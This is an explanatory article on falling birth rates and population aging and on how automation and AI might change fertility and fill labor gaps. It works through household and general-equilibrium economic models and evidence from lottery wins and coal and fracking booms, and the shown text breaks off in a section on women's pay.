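# Automation, AI and demographic decline in aging societies

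## Falling birth rates, aging and what automation could change

Birth rates have fallen in almost every country since the 1960s, and most people now live in places where parents have too few children to replace themselves. Over the same decades, machines have taken over a growing share of paid work, first in factories and more recently in offices. Some researchers ask whether robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will make people more or less likely to have children. Others take low birth rates as given and ask whether machines can replace the missing workers and the tax revenue they would have generated.

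### Measuring births and aging

Demographers mostly compare countries by the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College explains that the 2025 rate for the United States is the sum of the average births per woman that year at age 15, at age 16, and so on up to age 44. Because the TFR reflects a single year, it can mislead when people change the timing of births. If many women postpone a first child from their twenties to their thirties, the TFR drops for some years even if each of them ends up with as many children as she would have had anyway, and it partly recovers once the postponement stops. Demographers call this a tempo effect.

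The replacement level is the TFR at which each generation is as large as the last. In rich countries it is about 2.1, slightly more than 2, because roughly 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few girls die before reaching childbearing age. The replacement level is higher where child mortality is higher.

A simpler measure is the crude birth rate, the number of births in a year per 100 people (many sources give it per 1,000). The world rate fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary of new work from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The crude rate requires only counts of births and people, but it depends heavily on the ages of the population. A country with many people in their twenties can have a fairly high crude birth rate even when its TFR is already below replacement.

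The usual measure of aging is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people past working age for each person of working age. Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio, age old* (2025) uses the common cut-offs, comparing people aged 65 and over with those aged 15 to 64. A town with 20 people aged 65 or over and 60 people of working age has a ratio of one to three, or 33 percent. The cut-offs are rough, since many 18-year-olds study and many 67-year-olds work, but they are the same everywhere, so the ratio is good for comparisons.

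### World births and the population peak

The world total fertility rate (TFR) is about 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the UN Population Division still listed as its current projections in October 2026. Mothers under 18 had 4.7 million babies in 2024, or 3.5 percent of all births, which implies about 134 million births worldwide. Dividing by a population of 8.2 billion gives a crude birth rate of about 1.6 per 100 people, a little under the NBER's 1.71 for 2025. Differences of this size are normal. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of the world TFR: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau.

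Fertility fell below replacement in rich countries first. In *Downside of Fertility*, the economic historian Claudia Goldin dates the change in the United States and Europe to the mid-1970s. The Harvard economist David Bloom cites figures showing that the average TFR across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, fell from 3.29 in 1960 to 1.63 in 2019. By 2024, according to UN data cited in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, the TFR was below 2.1 in 131 of 237 countries and areas, which had 68 percent of the world's people.

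Forecasts disagree about when the world's population will peak. The UN's central projection is that it will grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly. The UN now puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade ago. *Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, argues that the peak will come much sooner. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the paper puts the peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

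Part of the gap comes from outdated data. Aris cites the paper's finding that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), a summary of the same paper, reports that births in Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were below the UN's figures. After correcting for this, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the world TFR at no more than 2.19, compared with 2.23 in the UN's baseline for 2026. They also put the world's replacement level at about 2.2, because child mortality is higher in poor countries and some of those countries have a more uneven sex ratio at birth.

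The claim that global fertility has fallen below replacement depends on a difference of a few hundredths of a child, which is less than the likely error in the statistics, as the two economists acknowledge. The gap of thirty years and 1.3 billion people between the projected population peaks depends mostly on future birth rates. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to data since 1950 from 236 countries and territories and found a downward country-specific trend in 219 of them, with none leveling off. If those trends continue, the result would be close to the UN's "low" scenario, in which population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053.

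Past errors favor the more pessimistic forecasts. The review *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) describes the UN's downward revisions as sizable and notes that fertility has fallen further in many countries that were already below replacement a decade ago. But a forecast that extends a recent fall for three decades is also uncertain, and some other projections are closer to the UN's. In November 2026 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, published a projection by Samir KC in which world population peaks around 2080 in the central scenario. In IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the population falls only 2.4 percent between the peak and 2100, then a further 58 percent by 2300, to about 4.2 billion.

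### The arithmetic of generations

Small differences in the TFR lead to large differences in births because the shortfall compounds over generations. Dividing the TFR by the replacement level of 2.1 gives the size of each generation relative to the one before it. At a TFR of 1.6, close to the OECD average, each generation is about 76 percent the size of the last, so births after three generations are about 44 percent of today's. At 0.8, roughly South Korea's level, each generation is about 38 percent the size of the last, and births after three generations are about 6 percent of today's.

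| TFR | Each generation, relative to the last | Births after three generations | Yearly change in births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1.6 | 76% | 44% | −0.9% |
| 1.2 | 57% | 19% | −1.8% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6% | −3.2% |

The last column assumes that mothers are 30 on average when they give birth, so three generations take about 90 years. The table leaves out migration. The UN expects immigration to reduce population decline in 50 countries, and emigration to add to the decline in 14 countries where fertility is already extremely low.

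Births stop falling only if the TFR returns to replacement, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". A country with a TFR of 1.6 has about 76 years before its births halve, which is enough time to change a pension system, while a country at 0.8 has only about 21 years.

### Why a population ages before it shrinks

A falling birth rate directly reduces only the youngest age groups. In most countries, today's adults belong to large generations born when families were bigger, so although each couple has fewer children, many couples are having them. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79 percent of the world's population growth up to 2054 to this effect, known as population momentum.

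A simplified example makes the order of events clearer. Suppose everyone in a country lives to 90, and the population is divided into young, middle and old generations of 30 years each. The middle generation does all the work and has all the children. The country has been growing, so it starts with 100,000 young people, 80,000 in the middle and 60,000 old. Then its total fertility rate drops to 1.6 and stays there.

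| | Young | Middle | Old | Total | Old per middle person | Young and old per middle person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 80 | 60 | 240 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| After 30 years | 76 | 100 | 80 | 256 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| After 60 years | 58 | 76 | 100 | 234 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| After 90 years | 44 | 58 | 76 | 178 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

For the first 30 years the population grows, even though births are down by a quarter. Workers also have an easier time of it, since each supports fewer children and only slightly more old people. Economists call this stretch the demographic dividend, and the UN expects the working-age population to go on growing through 2054 in about 100 countries. Then the last big generation retires, the smaller ones behind it take over the work, and the burden jumps. (The ratios are far higher than in any real country, because real working lives last longer than 30 years and many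 people die before 90.)

In the last two rows, the population keeps shrinking at a constant TFR, but the number of old people per worker stops rising and settles at a higher level. In this toy country that level is 1.3 at a TFR of 1.6, and it would be 1.0 at replacement and 2.6 at a TFR of 0.8. A country with very few births therefore has to support a much older population for as long as its birth rate stays low, while also shrinking every year.

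The world as a whole is at an early stage of population aging. People aged 65 and over already outnumber young children, according to a Census Bureau report covered in International Business Times' *Older People Surpass The Young In The World For The First Time* (2026). The UN projects that by the late 2070s there will be 2.2 billion people aged 65 and over, more than all the children under 18.

If a government persuaded couples to have more children in 2027, the first extra children would not join the workforce until about 2047, or later if they went to university. Until then they would need care and schooling, so the number of people each worker supports would rise before it fell. Apart from future migrants, the people who will be working in a country in the mid-2040s already live there, so any gaps in the workforce would have to be filled by migration, longer working lives, more people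 in paid work, or machines.

### Which machines

In this debate, advanced automation means four kinds of technology. Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble, mostly in factories. Care robots keep frail people company or help staff lift and watch over them. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code. AI agents use such software to carry out a series of steps, such as searching for information, filling in forms and running a program, while a person sets the goal and checks the result. All four can be labor-saving, meaning that the same output takes fewer workers.

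In a November 2024 brief, the UN's economic and social department advised countries that are past their population peak and aging fast to consider using technology, "including automation", to raise productivity at all ages (UN DESA, 2024).

### Two separate questions

That advice concerns the consequences of few births. Whether automation changes the number of births is a separate question. In a country where the TFR stays at 0.8, factories and care homes could run well with half the staff, and living standards could hold up while the population shrinks. Or AI could give parents so much free time that the TFR climbs back towards 2, and the country would still be short of workers for 20 years. Automation could also ease one problem while worsening the other, for instance by raising output per worker but leaving young people too unsure of their jobs to start a family.

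Whether automation's ability to fill labor gaps matters more than its effect on birth rates depends partly on what one thinks is wrong with low fertility. IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?* reports that the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz want governments to stop chasing a target birth rate and adapt pensions, labor markets and education instead. If they are right, governments mainly need to know how well machines can fill the gaps. Someone who worries about population decline itself has to care about births, however productive the remaining workers become.

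"Offsetting" low birth rates can mean raising output per person or keeping the whole economy growing, and the first can happen without the second. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick stress that governments pay pensions and debts out of the whole economy, so total output matters as well as output per person. A study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, summarized by the NBER, found that since 1950 lower birth rates have been associated with higher output per worker and have had no clear relationship with total output. But these are correlations, and they come largely from decades in which birth rates were well above the lowest rates today.

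### Career and family

Automation could affect births in several ways, but most of the economic arguments involve the tradeoff between having children and paid work. Raising a child takes money, and also time that a parent could otherwise spend earning, learning a job and winning promotion. Economists call this lost pay and career progress the opportunity cost of the child. In most couples the mother bears more of it, and for someone at the start of a good career it can easily be the largest cost of having a child.

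If AI makes a 30-year-old accountant more productive and her pay rises, she can afford a bigger flat and more childcare, which makes it easier to have a child. Economists call this the income effect. But each year she spends at home also costs her more in lost pay, which makes it harder to have a child. This is the substitution effect. If AI instead makes her skills less valuable, both effects reverse, because she has less money but also gives up less pay by stepping back from work. Knowing whether automation raises or lowers wages is therefore not enough to predict whether it will raise or lower births.

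The effect on births also depends on whose wages change. If a woman's partner earns more and her own pay stays the same, the couple has more money and she would lose no more pay than before by taking time off, so a child becomes easier to afford. If his job disappears and her pay rises, the couple may have the same income as before but a much stronger reason to put off having a baby, because they would lose more of that income if she took time off.

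## How automation changes the cost of having a child

The income and substitution effects come from a theory of the family that the American economist Gary Becker began in 1960. Becker treated children as something parents value and pay for over many years, like a house, and asked how incomes and prices affect the number of children they have. *When the Marriage Market Fails* (Shourian, 2025) traces the standard version of the theory to Becker's work and a 1973 paper by Willis.

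In this theory, the price of a child is what the parents spend on it plus the opportunity cost of their time. Automation can change wages, non-wage income, the time a child takes, and the price of the things a child needs.

Automation can change wages, other income, the time it takes to raise a child, and the price of the things a child needs.

### A formula for the number of children

Suppose a couple could earn w by working full time through the years in which they might raise children. They also have an income d that does not depend on work, such as dividends or a state benefit. Each child takes a share k of their working time and needs goods that cost p. If they have n children and spend c on themselves, their budget is

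c + (k·w + p)·n = w + d

Economists call the right-hand side full income, which is the money the couple would have if they never took an hour off. The price of a child, k·w + p, is the lost pay plus the purchases.

Assume that the couple's satisfaction is log c + log n. With logarithms each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one child to two is worth as much to them as going from two to four. One more unit of money spent on themselves adds 1/c to their satisfaction. The same unit spent on children buys 1/(k·w + p) of a child, which adds 1/(n·(k·w + p)). At the best choice these two gains are equal, since otherwise the couple could do better by moving money from one use to the other. It follows that (k·w + p)·n = c. The couple spends half of its full income on children and half on itself, which gives

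n = (w + d) / (2(k·w + p))

The table below uses illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimated from data. Each child takes a fifth of the couple's working time (k = 0.2) and needs goods worth a tenth of a full-time income (p = 0.1).

| Case | Full income (w + d) | Price of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: w = 1, d = 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| Wage doubles | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
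| Wage halves | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| Wage halves, dividends or transfers replace the lost income | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Machines halve the time a child takes | 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Machines halve the time but double the goods cost | 1 | 0.3 | 1.67 |

Doubling the wage raises the number of children by only a fifth, because the wages given up to care for each child also double. The small increase comes from nappies and rent taking a smaller share of the couple's income. If children required only time and no spending (p = 0), a couple with no other income would have 1/(2k) = 2.5 children whatever their wage. The income and substitution effects would cancel exactly because the model uses logarithmic utility. Under other assumptions about preferences, one effect would outweigh the other.

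With the wage halved, the couple has 1.25 children if nothing replaces the lost income and 2.5 if other income of d = 0.5 replaces it. The whole increase comes from the extra income, not from the lower wage making time cheaper, because the same couple with d = 0.5 and its old wage of 1 would also have 1.5/0.6 = 2.5 children. In general, a higher wage raises n when k·d is smaller than p and lowers it when k·d is larger. With these numbers, the switch comes at d = 0.5, where the wage makes no difference. Couples who live on wages alone have more children after a pay rise, and couples with more than 0.5 in other income have fewer.

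If machines push wages down, whether births rise or fall depends on who receives the income from the machines. Young couples could receive it through shares they own, through state payments funded by a tax, or not at all. The payment need not be as large as the one in the table, which replaces half of a full-time income. In the baseline, the couple spends a third of its time on children, so halving its wage reduces its actual pay by only a third of a full-time income. A payment of that size would give 2.08 children, still more than before.

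The formula implies that couples spend half of their full income on children, which is unrealistic. Putting a smaller weight on log n fixes this and lowers every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the comparisons between them still hold. A more serious weakness is that the formula treats the goods cost of a child as fixed. Most of the price of a nursery place pays for other people's labor, so it tends to rise with wages, and richer parents usually choose to spend more on each child. If p is always a tenth of the wage, the couple with no other income has 1.67 children at any wage.

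### Whose wage, and whose time

The formula can also show how much it matters whose wage changes. Shourian explains that in the versions of the theory that go back to Becker and Willis, the mother does the childcare. The father's wage is therefore simply income, like d. If each partner in the baseline couple could earn 0.5 and each child takes 40 percent of the mother's working time, the price of a child is again 0.3.

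| Case | Father's wage | Mother's wage | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Father's wage halves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Mother's wage halves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| Mother's wage doubles | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Father loses 0.25, mother gains 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

In the last row, the couple could earn as much as before but has a quarter fewer children. *Fertility and Family Labor Supply*, which uses Danish tax reforms, finds effects in the same directions. Higher wages for women lower fertility, and higher wages for men raise it. The difference depends on who does the childcare. If the father did half of it, the two wages would have the same effect.

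### Machines that save parents' time

The last two rows of the first table concern machines that change parenting itself. Halving the time a child takes is worth 0.1 per child to the baseline couple, so a machine or service that does this for less than 0.1 makes children cheaper. At a price of exactly 0.1, which doubles the goods cost of a child, the couple gains nothing.

For a higher-earning couple with a wage of 2, the same time saving is worth 0.2, so paying 0.1 for it lowers the price of a child from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the number of children from 2.0 to 2.5. At a wage of 0.5 the saving is worth only 0.05, so a couple that can refuse the machine will do so and stay at 1.25 children. Time-saving technology therefore adds births among high earners first, and among everyone else only when it gets cheap. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025), the economist Alícia Adserà describes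 four other channels through which AI is likely to change fertility inequalities over the next two decades, often widening them. The first is a labor market that polarizes between good and bad jobs.

Low earners could end up worse off than this. If every child at school comes to need an expensive learning tool, parents can't refuse it, and at a wage of 0.5 the number of children falls from 1.25 to 1.0.

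### An economy with AI capital

So far we have taken the wage and the dividends as given, but AI would change both at once. To work out how, economists build models of a whole economy in which the choices of firms and households determine wages, profits and interest rates. The most direct attempt is *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), by James Wabenga Yango of Université Laval in Quebec. It uses an overlapping-generations model, in which one generation works and has children while the previous one lives in retirement on its savings.

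Firms in the model produce output Y from ordinary capital K, hours of labor H and AI capital A:

Y = K^α × [H^ρ + (φ·A)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

The number φ is the productivity of AI capital, and α is the weight of ordinary capital, which Yango sets at 0.33. The square brackets combine human work and AI work. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. The higher σ is, the more easily firms can swap workers for AI. Yango sets σ at 2, so ρ is 0.5.

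In this economy, more AI capital raises output, which makes an hour of work more valuable, but it also takes over part of the work, which makes an hour less valuable. In Yango's calibration, with ordinary capital and hours held fixed, a 10 percent larger AI stock raises wages by 1.38 percent through the first effect and lowers them by 1.03 percent through the second, for a net gain of 0.35 percent. The two effects are equal when ρ = 1 − α, or equivalently when σ = 1/α = 1/0.33, about 3.03. AI raises wages if σ is below that figure and lowers them if it is above. Labor's share of income falls whenever σ is above 1, so when σ is between 1 and 3.03, wages rise but output grows faster.

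Yango then simulates small, temporary shocks, each with a standard deviation of 1 percent. When AI improves, the return on AI capital rises by 0.43 percent, output by 0.11 percent and the wage by 0.027 percent, while births rise only marginally. When the chance of surviving into retirement rises, workers save more for old age and spend less on everything else, and births fall by about 0.2 percent. AI shocks account for 0.1 percent of the variation in births that the two kinds of shock produce, and longevity shocks account for the rest. Yango warns that this split reflects how the model transmits shocks of equal size and is not evidence that longevity has mattered more than technology historically.

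### Where the extra births come from

Yango attributes the small increase in births to the income effect of higher wages, which outweighs the higher cost of parents' time. The paper's household equations suggest a different explanation.

A working household in the model values its own consumption c, its number of children n and its consumption in old age, all with logarithms. Children take a share κ of its time each and need no goods. The first step is the same as before: the last unit of money has to be worth as much spent on children as on consumption, so κ·w·n = c. Saving for old age follows the same logic. The household discounts the future by a factor β and lives to enjoy its savings with probability γ, and as a result it saves β·γ times as much as it consumes. Its full income w + d therefore splits into c for consumption, c for children and β·γ·c for savings. Dividing by the price of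 a child gives

n = (w + d) / (κ·w·(2 + β·γ)) = (1 + d/w) / (κ·(2 + β·γ))

A child requires only time in this model, so the wage w affects the number of children n only through the ratio of dividends to wages, d/w. A pay rise alone leaves n unchanged if the household has no dividends and lowers it if it does. Births rise only if dividends grow faster than wages. Yango's appendix contains the same rule, that AI raises fertility when full income rises by a larger proportion than the wage.

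With Yango's values (κ = 0.1949, β = 0.96, γ = 0.93), the formula gives 1.77 children for a household with no dividends. The model's household has 2, so its dividends must be worth about 13 percent of a full-time wage. The dividends come from firms' market power, which lets them charge about 11 percent more than their costs. A tenth of their revenue is therefore profit, and the working generation receives it. If AI capital grows by 10 percent, output and profits rise by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, so the number of children (n) rises from 2 to about 2.002.

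If AI halved labor's share of income, from 53 percent to about 27 percent, the same equations would give about 2.2 children. The effect is modest because most capital income in the model goes to retired people, as the return on their savings, and they are past having children.

According to Yango, the wage and fertility responses both change sign once σ passes 3.03. The algebra is clear for wages, but the result for births is doubtful. When AI lowers wages and raises output, dividends rise relative to wages, so births should go up under the household formula. Yango also announces a reversal in the simulations, but then describes the fertility response as fading until it is "negligible" when AI and labor are perfect substitutes. Slow investment and changing asset prices could temporarily lower dividends relative to wages after a shock, which might explain part of the difference. In the long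 run, the threshold that matters for births in these equations is σ = 1, where AI starts to reduce labor's share of income.

That complicates the choice of σ. Yango notes that direct estimates for AI are scarce and relies on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital in general. Survey evidence centers on 0.4 to 0.6, estimates built up from individual firms center on 0.5 to 0.7, and the highest figure cited is about 1.3. Yango presents 2 as a cautious choice, which is true for the wage because all of these estimates are far below 3.03. But if σ were 0.5, AI would raise labor's share, dividends would fall relative to wages, and births would drop slightly. The estimates also come from machines and buildings that could do little of what a bookkeeper or a programmer does. Software that can do most of the tasks in a job may be much easier to substitute for a worker, but nobody has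 yet measured how much easier.

### What else the model assumes

Because dividends have such a large effect on the number of children in Yango's model, it matters who receives them. The model gives every working household an equal stake in the firms. In real economies a small number of people hold most shares, and many of them are past the age of having children. For a young worker with no shares, d is zero and the formula gives 1.77 children however good the AI becomes. If the average is 2 because a few households collect most of the profits, those households must have the extra children.

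The model's population is also very unlike an aging one. Yango sets the time cost so that n equals 2, and each working household becomes n working households in the next generation. The workforce therefore doubles every generation, and there are 0.465 retired people for each worker. A stable population would need n = 1, with 0.93 retired people per worker, so n = 2 does not correspond to the replacement level of 2.1 that the paper's introduction compares American fertility with. A country with a total fertility rate of 1.6 would have an n of about 0.76. Doubling κ would bring n down to 1 without changing the percentage effects in the household formula, but it would change saving and capital per worker, and so the wage and the interest rate.

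Yango's parameter values also don't fit the length of the model's periods. People who work in one period are retired in the next, so a period has to last around 30 years, but a discount factor of 0.96 and a depreciation rate of 8 percent are standard values for a single year. Over 30 years, 0.96 compounds to about 0.29. With that value, a 1 percent rise in the chance of surviving into retirement lowers births by 0.12 percent in the household formula, compared with 0.31 percent under Yango's value. The effect of longevity, which dominates the paper's results on fertility, shrinks by more than half.

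The simulated shocks are also tiny compared with recent changes in AI. Yango cites an estimate by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey that the quality-adjusted output of the American AI sector grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. A simulation of a 1 percent improvement that fades away is little help in understanding a change that large. The household formula is probably the most useful part of the paper for questions about births, since it holds for any size of change as long as people's preferences are roughly logarithmic.

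### Models with other answers

Minoru Watanabe, an economist at Hokusei Gakuen University in Japan, starts from almost the same household in *Robot tax and endogenous fertility in an Overlapping Generations Model* (2023) and gets the opposite result. In this model, raising a child requires a fixed amount of goods as well as time, young households receive no dividends, and robots are perfect substitutes for workers. Savers can invest in robots, which compete with workers, or in ordinary capital, which makes workers more productive. A tax on robots moves savings into ordinary capital and raises wages. Young households live on wages alone, so they have more children.

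In Watanabe's numerical example, a robot tax of 50 percent raises births from 1.727 to 1.848 per household. Output per person also rises, from 14.29 without the tax to 14.42 at a tax of 30 percent, but falls slightly at higher rates. The government discards the revenue in this model, so giving it to young parents would raise births further. The effect on births comes entirely from the fixed goods cost, which in the example is larger than the time cost. Without the fixed goods cost, the tax would raise wages and leave births unchanged. In Watanabe's follow-up paper, *Robot tax, unemployment and endogenous fertility in an overlapping generations model*, which adds unemployment, the tax again raises fertility and also raises employment.

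*Fertility choices, Demographics and Automation* (2023), by Derick Almeida and Tiago Sequeira of the University of Coimbra, covers only workers whose jobs robots can take. In its model, firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, and machines take over more complex tasks as they improve. When robots become 10 percent more productive in the model, the share of automated tasks rises from 50 to 61 percent among those that require training, and from 25 to 27.5 percent among those that rely on innate abilities such as sight and dexterity. The displaced worker's wage falls by 3.4 percent relative to GDP, and that worker's fertility rises by 3.4 percent.

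This gain in births depends on an assumption. Almeida and Sequeira hold consumption constant as a share of output while the wage falls, so time away from work loses the displaced worker less income, while the worker's living standard keeps up with the economy. This matches the fourth row of the first table, where the wage halves and the lost income is replaced, but they don't specify who replaces it. If the worker's consumption fell in line with the wage, births would not change. The result also depends on children having no fixed cost. When Almeida and Sequeira add one, the gain shrinks, and they conclude that it could reverse.

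The same paper contains an argument in the other direction. As machines take over simpler tasks, people need more schooling to get a job, and schooling is a large part of the cost of a child. In the illustrative formula, raising the goods cost from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the baseline from 1.67 children to 1.43. Parents who expect their children to compete with AI may well spend more on each child, whatever has happened to their own pay.

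In some models, birth rates can either fall or rise. Peralta and Gil (2025), in *Automation, Education, and Population*, let people choose their education as well as their number of children, and find that steadily growing wages can accompany falling or rising birth rates, in line with recent data for different skill groups. Bishnu and Jain (2026), in *Fertility in an Unequal, Innovative World*, combine technical progress with inequality and find that fertility falls as countries develop and rises again at high incomes. Depending on how progress and inequality interact, their model economy can also end in what they call an "Empty Planet".

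All of these models cover how many children people have but leave out when they have them. Claudio Costanzo's *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* treats a birth as an irreversible investment that takes up part of the parents' careers. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to wait, and so do women who expect their wages to fall, since they will lose less pay by taking time off later. Those who expect better careers have a reason to have a child soon, before time off costs them more. Postponement can also become permanent. In Costanzo's (2025) simulations, changes in the timing of births go together with changes in the share of people who remain childless.

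The simple formula treats gains and losses almost alike, so uncertainty would not matter much. If automation raised one couple's wage by a quarter and cut another's by a quarter, the first would have 1.79 children and the second 1.5, an average of 1.64 compared with 1.67 before. Engle, Pang and Zhou (2026) propose a different theory in *Asymmetric Fertility Elasticities*, in which families judge their living standard against what they are used to. When a bad shock pushes them below that level, they cut back sharply on children to protect their living standard, but when things go well they respond only a little. If they are right, automation that creates as many winners as losers would still lower the number of births.

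## What studies of income shocks say about births

Ordinary pay data are a poor guide to how money affects births because they mix the income effect with the substitution effect, and because people with different pay may also differ in education, health or how much they want children. Economists therefore look for events that change people's income for reasons unrelated to their families. Lottery wins raise income without changing wages. Mining booms raise men's pay far more than women's, while changes in the mix of industries have raised women's pay relative to men's. Automation could have any of these effects, depending on whose work it replaces and who owns the machines.

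### Lottery winners

In *Fortunate Families?*, the most carefully controlled lottery study, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) linked about 77,000 players in Sweden aged 18 to 44 to national registers and counted the children they had over the next ten years. The researchers compared only players who had the same chance of each prize, so luck alone decided who got 50,000 kronor and who got 5 million. Most prizes were tiny, and the results depend mainly on about 2,200 prizes of more than 100,000 kronor.

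For every million kronor won (about $140,000 in 2010), winners had 0.012 more children after two years, 0.029 more after five and 0.033 more after ten. People who won very small prizes had 0.39 children on average over those ten years, so a million kronor raised births by about 8 percent. The average winner was 34, so most of the women were near the end of their fertile years after ten years. The gain had not reversed by then, which suggests that some of the extra births would not otherwise have happened. The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because when the economists corrected for the number of effects they tested, the five-year result held up but the ten-year result narrowly missed their threshold for statistical significance.

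Male winners had 0.056 more children after ten years and female winners 0.008 more, although the difference between men and women could be due to chance. A million kronor made an unmarried man 30 percent more likely to marry within five years, and Cesarini and colleagues estimate that changes in marriage and divorce account for 20 to 40 percent of the men's extra births.

In the United States, lottery money seems to have changed when people had children much more than how many they had. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility* (Bulman, Goodman and Isen, 2025) uses tax records for 888,000 people who won at least $1,000 between the ages of 25 and 44. It compares winners of large and small prizes before and after the win, with people who won years later as a further control group. Each $100,000 won raised the chance of having a baby in the following year by 0.4 percentage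 points, and by 0.9 points among winners without children. After five years the effect on total births was indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.01 children per $100,000. Only prizes above $1 million led to larger families, and that result is marginally significant.

Cesarini and colleagues put their results on the same scale as those from an earlier version of the American study and a study of 584,000 winners in Taiwan, where birth rates are among the lowest in the world. The table shows how many extra children 100 winners of $100,000 would have within five years.

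| Country | Extra children per 100 winners | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.11 | 0.90 |
| Taiwan | 1.36 | 0.40 |
| United States | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Weighted average | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The gap between Sweden and the United States is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain some of it. Bulman and colleagues attribute the gap to law and social norms, because they found no difference between male and female winners even for prizes similar in size to the Swedish ones. The weighted average is probably the best single guess, at about one extra child for every hundred people who receive $100,000.

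In the American data, four times as many new parents in the comparison group worked or studied in the year of the birth as did neither. Among the extra births that followed a lottery win, nearly twice as many parents did neither. Winners seem to have used the money to stay at home with a baby they would probably have had a few years later. An AI dividend that let parents take time off might likewise raise the TFR for only a few years.

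### Booms that raised men's pay

Coal prices rose in the 1970s to more than twice their 1960s level, then fell back to their 1970 level by 1990. Black, Kolesnikova and colleagues (2011), in *Are Children "Normal"?*, used this cycle to study families in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Miners were mostly men, and in the 32 counties that depended most on coal, men's pay rose sharply during the boom, while women's employment fell relative to counties without coal. When coal raised a county's total earnings by 10 percent, births to married women rose by about 7 percent a year later. An ordinary 10 percent rise in earnings was associated with only a 1 percent rise in births.

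The effect on completed family size was much smaller. Black and colleagues followed women born in 1946, who were 24 when the boom began. Between the ages of 26 and 34, those in coal counties had 0.18 more children than those in comparison counties. In the 1990 census, when the women were about 44, the gap in total children was only 0.025. Some women had moved, and the two figures use different census measures, but the most likely explanation is that women had most of the extra births earlier than they otherwise would have.

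The boom and the bust still affected family size. Women born in the 1940s reached their thirties during the boom, and in nine of the ten birth years those in coal counties ended up with more children than women elsewhere. Women born in the 1950s reached their thirties during the bust, and those in coal counties ended up with fewer children than women elsewhere in every birth year. Black and colleagues put the total swing at about 0.10 children per woman, or 3 percent. They divide this by a 6 percent swing in earnings per worker to get an income elasticity of about 0.5, meaning that births rise by 5 percent when income rises by 10 percent. They call this estimate "highly speculative".

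The estimated elasticity of births to earnings is probably too high, because the 6 percent it relies on is a difference between two yearly growth rates. Earnings per worker in coal counties grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere during the boom and about 3 points a year slower during the bust. Over seven years of boom, the gap adds up to more than 20 percent. If families responded to the whole gain, the elasticity would be about 0.15.

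Fracking, which releases oil and gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, set off a similar boom in the 2000s. Kearney and Wilson (2017), in *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, compared 2,044 areas of the United States from 1997 to 2012, and used the location of oil-bearing shale to predict where drilling would take off. For each $1,000 of new production per resident, men's average earnings rose by 3.8 percent and the number of jobs men held by 5.2 percent. Women's earnings rose about half as much. Annual births rose by 6 per 1,000 women aged 18 to 34, or between 5 and 6 percent.

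About 40 percent of these extra births were to unmarried women, and marriage rates did not rise. Kearney and Wilson also reexamined the coal boom and found that both marriages and births to married women rose, while births to unmarried women fell. They suspect that social norms changed between the two booms. If so, a rise in men's pay today could increase births without increasing marriage rates.

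The estimated effect of fracking on births to married women is much smaller if the analysis allows each area its own long-run trend, and the effect on other births disappears. Kearney and Wilson argue that such trends absorb part of the real response. Higher pay for men was also only part of the money fracking brought in. Kearney and Wilson cite an estimate that each $1 million of new oil and gas brought a county $80,000 in wages and $132,000 in royalties and business income, so some of the extra births may have resulted from royalty income rather than men's higher pay.

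### Women's pay relative to men's

Higher pay for women has usually reduced births. Black and colleagues describe a study by the economist T. Paul Schultz on late nineteenth-century Sweden, where women did most of the dairy work and men did most of the grain and forestry work. When the world price of dairy products rose relative to other prices, women's time became more valuable and births fell.

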